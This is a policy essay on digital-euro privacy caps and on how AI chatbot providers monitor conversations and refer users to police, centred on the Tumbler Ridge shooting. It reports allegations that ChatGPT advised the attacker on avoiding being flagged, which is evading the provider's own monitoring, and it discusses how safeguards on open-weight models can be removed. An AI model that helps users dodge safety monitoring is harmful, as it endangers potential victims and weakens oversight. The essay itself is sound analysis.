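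Both institutions want an online and an offline mode. The Parliament's negotiator, Fernando Navarrete, had earlier proposed allowing the online mode only if no private payment system covered all of Europe by then. *Das sind die strittigen Fragen beim Digitalen Euro* (Pitz, 2026) reports that banks praised the idea because they fear losing deposits and fees. The long dispute over the two modes was therefore mainly about the online one, which keeps records.

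On limits, the Parliament and the Council disagree mainly about who sets the ceiling on how much a person may hold. The Parliament would let the European Commission set it, with a right for the Parliament and the Council to object. The Council wants to set it itself. The two also have to agree on exactly which personal data central banks and providers may process.

The law was still in draft in early December. Euronews' *Lagarde's early exit will not delay the digital euro, ECB says* (2026) reports that an ECB official cited a pledge to agree on it by the end of the year. According to The Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to digital euro with 2027 pilot plans revealed* (2026), a pilot with 36 payment providers should start in the second half of 2027, with central bank staff as users. The ECB hopes to be ready to issue the currency in 2029.

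### How a cap changes a large secret payment

The ECB has examined holding limits of €500 to €3,000 per person, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *EU Council clears the way for digital euro*. It was studying whether people would move too much money out of banks, not how to stop crime. The final limit is undecided, and the Commission could set a lower one for offline digital euros to prevent money laundering.

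If the offline limit were €3,000, moving €1 million at once would take 334 full devices. Under the Parliament's text, each person has one limit to divide among all their accounts and devices, so the payer would need 334 people with accounts in their own names, and the recipient would need as many people with empty devices. €1 million in €500 notes weighs a little over two kilograms. The ECB stopped issuing those notes in 2019 because of concern about crime, but existing ones remain valid.

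Two people could instead repeat a €3,000 payment 334 times. But the payer would have to keep reloading, and the recipient would have to unload or spend the money each time. Software could easily flag this pattern in the loading records.

The cap therefore means that a large secret payment requires coordinating many people, any of whom might talk or make a mistake. The table shows the chance that no payer exposes the scheme if each independently has a 0.1 percent or 1 percent chance of doing so.

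| Offline limit | Payers needed for €1 million | Nobody exposes it (0.1% each) | Nobody exposes it (1% each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10,000 | 100 | 90% | 37% |
| €3,000 | 334 | 72% | 3.5% |
| €1,000 | 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% |
| €500 | 2,000 | 14% | practically zero |

Criminals already know how to find such people. In 2023 a Europol-coordinated operation identified more than 10,000 "money mules", who let others move money through their accounts. If each mule charged €50, hiring 334 would cost €16,700, less than 2 percent of the sum. The cap is a serious obstacle only if mules run a real risk of getting caught.

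Software agents could make the coordination easier by recruiting mules and scheduling their payments. The rule that devices must be close together would slow this down, but a gang could collect the mules' phones in one room and have software make the payments. The gang would still need hundreds of real people who had passed an identity check. The Parliament also wants the Commission to report, within three years of the launch, on whether offline payments could work at a distance. If they could, agents on phones in different countries could pay each other without anyone gathering the devices.

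A cap works best against crimes whose harm grows with the money involved, such as large-scale laundering. It does little against a €2,000 bribe or a plumber who hides his income. It is also weak against terrorism, which can require little money. French officials estimated that the Paris attacks of November 2015 cost less than €30,000, an amount that ten devices could hold.

### How much crime depends on cash

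In *The Curse of Cash* (2016), the economist Kenneth Rogoff argued for gradually withdrawing large notes. About four-fifths of American currency by value was in $100 notes, far more than ordinary people seemed to hold or use. He thought that tax evaders and criminals accounted for much of the demand. He proposed keeping small notes, which let people make everyday purchases privately but are awkward in large amounts. A million dollars weighs about 10 kilograms in hundreds and 100 kilograms in tens.

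Some evidence supports a link between cash and crime. In *Less Cash, Less Crime* (2017), Richard Wright and colleagues studied Missouri in the 1990s, when counties switched at different times from welfare cheques, which people usually cashed, to electronic cards. Crime fell by nearly a tenth after the switch. Much of the drop may have come from people carrying less money for robbers to steal, so it is weak evidence about secret payments. More direct evidence comes from Italy, where the government raised its limit on cash payments from €1,000 to €3,000 in 2016. Economists found that tax evasion then grew where people used more cash.

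India's experience was less encouraging. In November 2016 the government cancelled notes that made up 86 percent of the country's cash by value, hoping that people with illegal hoards would not dare to deposit them. More than 99 percent of the money was returned to the banks. Some hoarders had paid other people to deposit it for them, much as a gang might use mules to get around a cap on offline digital euros.

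Records don't stop crime unless someone acts on them. Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion, much of it suspicious, passed through accounts at the Estonian branch of Danske Bank. AI could make such records much more useful to investigators, which strengthens the case for examining records of the large payments that banks already keep. The case for recording every small payment is weaker. In 2018 the European Commission concluded that limits on cash would help against money laundering but do little against terrorist financing.

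### Payment records and dissent

Governments have also used payment records against their opponents. After Russia banned Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation as extremist in 2021, prosecutors used bank records to charge dozens of people who had donated to it, often in small amounts. In 2019, protesters in Hong Kong queued to buy train tickets with cash because they feared police could trace their travel cards.

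Democracies can do this too. In February 2022 Canada used emergency powers to make banks freeze about 280 accounts linked to protesters who had blocked Ottawa and several border crossings. The blockades did economic damage, but a federal court ruled in 2024 that the government was not justified in using those powers.

These examples don't show how often governments abuse payment records, and the studies of cash and crime don't measure the value of being able to dissent. But the two kinds of evidence mostly concern different amounts. A train ticket or a donation usually involves far less than €3,000, while large-scale laundering involves far more. A cap can therefore protect much of what dissidents need while making the largest secret transfers harder.

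The offline mode would not have helped Navalny's donors, however, because most could not meet his staff in person. Martin Schirdewan, a left-wing member of the European Parliament, wants small online payments to be as anonymous as possible, and Pitz reports similar proposals from across the political spectrum. The Parliament's text only asks the Commission to study the idea. Limiting the size of each payment would not be enough, because software could split a large sum into thousands of small online payments within seconds. Someone would have to limit each person's total without recording where the money went. In 2019 the ECB tested one way to do this by giving each user a fixed supply of "anonymity vouchers" that expired and could not be passed on.

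Some people need protection from being cut off more than they need secrecy. The Parliament's text would let the Commission restore access to digital euro services for people who lost it because of certain foreign sanctions. It offers no similar protection against an EU government that orders a provider to freeze an account.

### Protecting cash in constitutions

On 8 March 2026 Swiss voters rejected a campaign group's initiative on cash but approved the government's alternative by a large majority. The alternative moves two existing rules into the constitution: the franc is the country's currency, and the Swiss National Bank must guarantee the supply of cash. Slovakia added a right to pay in cash to its constitution in 2023, and Hungary did so in 2025.

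Such provisions make it harder to abolish cash, but they don't guarantee anonymity. The EU's €10,000 ceiling will apply in Slovakia and Hungary despite their constitutions. Cash also can't protect people if shops refuse it. The Parliament's economic committee has backed a separate law that would ban "no cash" signs and require governments to keep cash accessible, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back digital euro plan with strict privacy and cash safeguards* (2026).

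The size of the digital euro's unmonitored space would be easier to change. Positive Money, a campaign group, hopes that lawmakers will raise the holding limit and eventually remove it. Without a holding limit, the obstacle to large secret payments would also disappear, unless a separate offline limit remained. The Commission could reduce the offline limit, and the reduction would take effect unless the Parliament or the Council objected within three months. The Parliament's text requires the Commission to keep offline payments usable and about as private as cash, but it sets no minimum for the limit.

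## Conversations with AI systems: what providers read and report

AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to look for in chatbot conversations, how long to keep the text, and when to call the police, whereas EU lawmakers will set the maximum size of a private digital payment.

### How providers monitor conversations

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how classifiers, reasoning models and other automated tools check what ChatGPT users write and how they use their accounts. When these tools flag something, trained staff read it in context and can dismiss it, ban the user, or send the case for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that, under the rules OpenAI explained in 2025, the company did not automatically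 refer suicidal users to the police.

Bans are far more common than calls to the police. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but that includes accounts banned for breaking its rules on supported countries, so the total is a poor guide to how many were dangerous. Child abuse material is a special case because American law requires companies to report any they find. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports for the same six months.

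Governments can also ask for conversations. OpenAI received 146 legal demands for the content of users' accounts in the first half of 2026, plus 28 emergency requests. In the previous half-year, it disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 such demands and one of 10 emergency requests. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police on its own initiative between July and September 2026. Outside child abuse cases, the police now probably learn what someone told ChatGPT more often from these referrals than from legal demands or emergency requests. Referrals don't need the judge's approval that a demand for content usually requires.

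Deleting a conversation does not always remove it. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, unless it needs them for legal or security reasons. Under its 2025 terms, Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if the user lets it train on them. If a chat breaks its rules, Anthropic can keep the chat for two years and the scores its safety software gave it for seven. Google can keep a Gemini chat for up to three years if its reviewers have read it, even after the user deletes it.

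OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved business customers "zero data retention", which means they don't store the text after the model has answered. Software can still check the text as it passes through, and Anthropic keeps the results of its safety checks. A law firm can therefore buy more confidentiality than is available to a person asking about her own divorce.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

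On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself, DW reports.

In June 2025, eight months before the attack, OpenAI's software flagged ChatGPT conversations in which she described gun violence, and the company banned her account. According to Mother Jones (2026), several employees debated whether to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of "credible and imminent" risk. The Wall Street Journal broke the story after the attack, and OpenAI confirmed it.

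She then used a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed her. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that OpenAI found the second account only after the police released the attacker's name, and that it then shared the account with the police.

The content of the conversations is much less certain. In September Mother Jones published what it said were extracts, without describing its sources. According to the Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the allegations are that OpenAI banned the first account over a planned attack on a well-known shopping mall, and that on the second, ChatGPT advised her on how to avoid being flagged again and discussed shooting people in a classroom. If the extracts are genuine, ChatGPT was helping her evade OpenAI's own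 monitoring. British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California for negligence, and its attorney general says the company refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The police say every company they asked for data has complied.

### What the company and the government changed

OpenAI had begun loosening its criteria for referrals before the shooting. Its reviewers can now refer someone who hasn't mentioned a target, a weapon and a time, and mental health experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for not alerting the police. In October the company announced that ChatGPT would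 give all users less detail about past mass attacks and answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats contain warning signs.

OpenAI gave no breakdown of the 200 referrals that followed, so nobody outside the company knows how many concerned real plans or what the police did about them.

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June. The bill would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful answers and direct users in crisis to human help. McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026) explains that companies would also have to describe any procedure for reporting serious risks to the police and disclose how often they use it. But the bill sets no threshold for reporting, and Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* notes that it does not generally require companies to search for harmful content. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for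 amendments* (2026) reports that in early December a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year.

An Epoch Times article by opponents of the bill argues that its vague duties and fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue will still push companies to report too much to the police. That is plausible, because a company that fails to report a killer faces lawsuits and public anger, while someone it reports by mistake may never find out why the police came. Publishing the number of referrals would help only a little. Parliament could better correct the imbalance by also requiring companies to publish how many referrals proved groundless, which they can know only if the police tell them.

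The bill exempts private messages between people. Yet The Logic observes that what people tell chatbots is much more intimate than what they post on social media. A teenager who describes a violent fantasy to a friend on Signal would have more protection than one who describes it to ChatGPT.

### What a lower threshold would have caught

A lower threshold would have given the police the attacker's name in June 2025, but it is uncertain what they would have done with it. The reported target was a mall, so a warning would not have pointed to the school. Officers had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. Evidence of plans for a mass shooting might have persuaded them to search for guns again or ask a court to order their removal. A coroner's inquest will examine both the role of AI and whether public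 services failed, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

Banning her without telling anyone may have been the worst available option, because she learned that someone had noticed but could still start again on an account with no history.

A threshold applies to everyone, though, and most people who write about shootings are novelists, gamers, frightened students or angry people who will never hurt anyone. Suppose that in one year 80,000 users write something violent enough to worry a reviewer, and 20 of them will go on to attack someone. Under a strict rule, reviewers might refer 800 people, roughly OpenAI's current yearly rate, including 10 of the 20 attackers. Under a looser rule, they might refer 16,000 people, including 18 of the attackers. Finding those eight additional attackers would take 15,200 more referrals,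 or 1,900 for each. These numbers are invented, but looser rules are likely to require more referrals for each additional attacker found, because reviewers refer the clearest cases first.

Whether 1,900 referrals are too many depends on what happens to the people referred. If a trained officer talks to each of them and destroys the record afterwards, many voters would accept 1,900 referrals to prevent a school shooting. But police visits can go badly. In 2020 an officer in New Brunswick shot and killed Chantel Moore, an Indigenous woman, during a welfare check. The police can also keep a record of someone for years, as the Irish police did with people they had cleared after mistaken reports of child abuse images.

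Companies can also alert someone the user knows, a step between banning an account and calling the police. OpenAI already alerts some parents when their teenager seems to be in acute distress, without showing them the conversation. In April it announced a similar feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. These alerts help people who have someone reliable to turn to, but they would be dangerous for a person whose distress comes from the parent or partner being alerted.

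### The case for confidentiality

People tell AI systems things they have told nobody else. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people a week. Others ask whether a lump might be cancer, whether their immigration status is safe, or whether what their husband does to them is a crime. Some will stop asking such questions if they expect the provider to report what they say.

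In a July 2025 podcast interview, Altman said that conversations with an AI should have the same kind of legal protection as those with a therapist, doctor or lawyer. He had a business reason to say so, because OpenAI was fighting a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times. The court in that case had ordered OpenAI to keep even the chats that users deleted. It later made the company hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

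Courts have so far given such conversations little protection. In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York let prosecutors use documents that a fraud defendant had created with Claude while preparing his defence. The judge reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, and that the defendant could not expect confidentiality because Anthropic's terms allowed the company to collect his chats and disclose them to the authorities.

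The argument for a privilege is the one the US Supreme Court accepted for psychotherapists in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). Patients won't speak frankly if a court can later hear what they said, so without the privilege much of the evidence would never exist. Privileges for human professionals also have exceptions for danger. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), Canada's Supreme Court held that a lawyer's duty of secrecy can give way when an identifiable person or group faces a clear and imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI's original threshold for reporting was close to this standard, but under its new one the company reports people whose confidences a lawyer might have to keep.

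There is some evidence that a duty to report can backfire. After a 1976 California ruling, many American states required therapists to warn the potential victims of violent patients. Griffin Edwards's *Doing Their Duty* (2014) compared states that adopted mandatory duties at different times and estimated that the laws increased homicides by about 5 percent. Patients may have stopped mentioning violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided patients who had them. The estimate is uncertain because states that passed these laws may have differed in other ways. The comparison with chatbots is also imperfect, because a chatbot can't treat someone as a therapist can. Still, the study gives legislators reason to doubt that more reporting always reduces violence.

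A privilege would stop courts and the police from demanding a conversation, but it would not by itself stop the provider from reading it or volunteering it. A chatbot company also lacks a therapist's licence, training and duty to act in the patient's interest, and it may profit from keeping the user talking. The company might even use the privilege to hide its own failures. British Columbia, for example, wants the Tumbler Ridge chats partly to show what ChatGPT told the attacker. Lawmakers could prevent such concealment by giving the privilege to the user alone, as they do for patients, and by excluding lawsuits over harm that the AI system may have caused.

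### Finding patterns without reading conversations

Andrew Trask, Ben Garfinkel, Eric Drexler and colleagues (2020) argue in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* that the choice between privacy and oversight often results from crude tools. An overseer who needs one fact usually has to receive a whole file and can then copy it and use it for anything. An airport sniffer dog avoids this by detecting explosives without revealing what else is in the bag.

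They divide the problem into five parts. Input privacy means a system can process data without anyone seeing it. Output privacy means the result doesn't reveal more than intended. Two kinds of verification establish that the data is genuine and that the system ran the agreed calculation on it. Flow governance covers who can change the rules about what information goes where. SecureDNA, the system for screening DNA orders, provides much of the input and output privacy.

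Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) applies output privacy to chats. Claude summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts can then see, for instance, that many people ask for help with job applications, without opening anyone's chat. In a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations, Clio recovered the true mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy.

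Clio has also exposed a network of accounts that were producing spam to manipulate search engines, although each conversation looked harmless by itself. A tool of this kind can reduce false alarms too. Clio showed that Anthropic's safety classifiers were wrongly flagging some people who had uploaded their CVs or asked about combat in Dungeons & Dragons.

But Clio protects people's privacy by hiding anything that only a few people do, so it can't find one person planning an attack. If its operators lower the minimum group size to find that person, or trace a suspicious group back to its accounts, as Anthropic must have done to remove the spammers, Clio no longer protects the privacy of the people in that group.

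Another design would let software read every conversation in sealed hardware and release only those it judged dangerous. Innocent users would be much better off than when any employee with access can browse their chats, but each false alarm would still expose a whole conversation to a reviewer. Someone would also have to define "dangerous", since the same hardware and mathematical guarantees could be used to detect planned protests as well as planned shootings. The company could publish its categories and let auditors confirm that the software looks for nothing else, but a government could pass a law adding a category. Anthropic could refuse to let the Department of War use Claude for mass surveillance, but it would be in a much weaker position to resist a valid law about its own users.

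Structured transparency therefore reduces the dilemma but does not remove it. It exposes fewer innocent people, and the remaining dispute is about what to search for, which legislators can at least debate in public.

The same hardware can also block the provider's access to conversations. Moxie Marlinspike, who argued that moral progress needs undetected lawbreaking, launched an AI service called Confer in late 2025. Messages stay encrypted until they reach a sealed part of the server, which proves to the user's device what software it is running. The operator can't read the chats, so it can't report anyone. The model can still refuse a dangerous request or urge someone to call a crisis line. Refusals offer protection without a record or an informant, but a user can keep rephrasing a refused request without anyone noticing the pattern.

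### Models that run where no provider can see

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer or a rented server. The developer never sees the conversations and can't ban the user or withdraw the model. Users can also remove the model's safeguards with a little extra training. The largest open models need expensive hardware, but smaller ones run on a laptop.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. In October Epoch AI put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. If that gap holds, by the middle of 2027 people will be able to download a model that hacks as well as GPT-6.2 Astra and use it with nobody monitoring them. Providers' monitoring therefore delays the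 most dangerous uses by months, which gives defenders time to repair software.

Attackers are already exploiting gaps in provider monitoring. On 24 November 2026, according to CyberScoop, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The resold access shows that provider monitoring fails even for some closed models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

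There are good reasons to keep open models available despite this. A hospital can analyse patients' records without sending them to another company. A journalist in a dictatorship can ask questions that a provider might have to report. Outside researchers can study the weights directly, and businesses don't depend on a few suppliers that may raise prices or cut them off. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that critics should measure marginal risk, meaning the harm an open model adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, closed models and other tools. By that standard, an open model that helps someone write a phishing email adds little risk, while one that could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus would add a great deal.

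Developers can leave some dangerous knowledge out of a model instead of monitoring how people use it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats from the data used to train small models. The models kept their general abilities and resisted substantial attempts to teach them the missing material. They could still use such information when it was in the prompt, so an attacker with the right documents could get around the filtering. The method suits biology better than hacking, because breaking into software takes largely the same knowledge as writing and repairing it.
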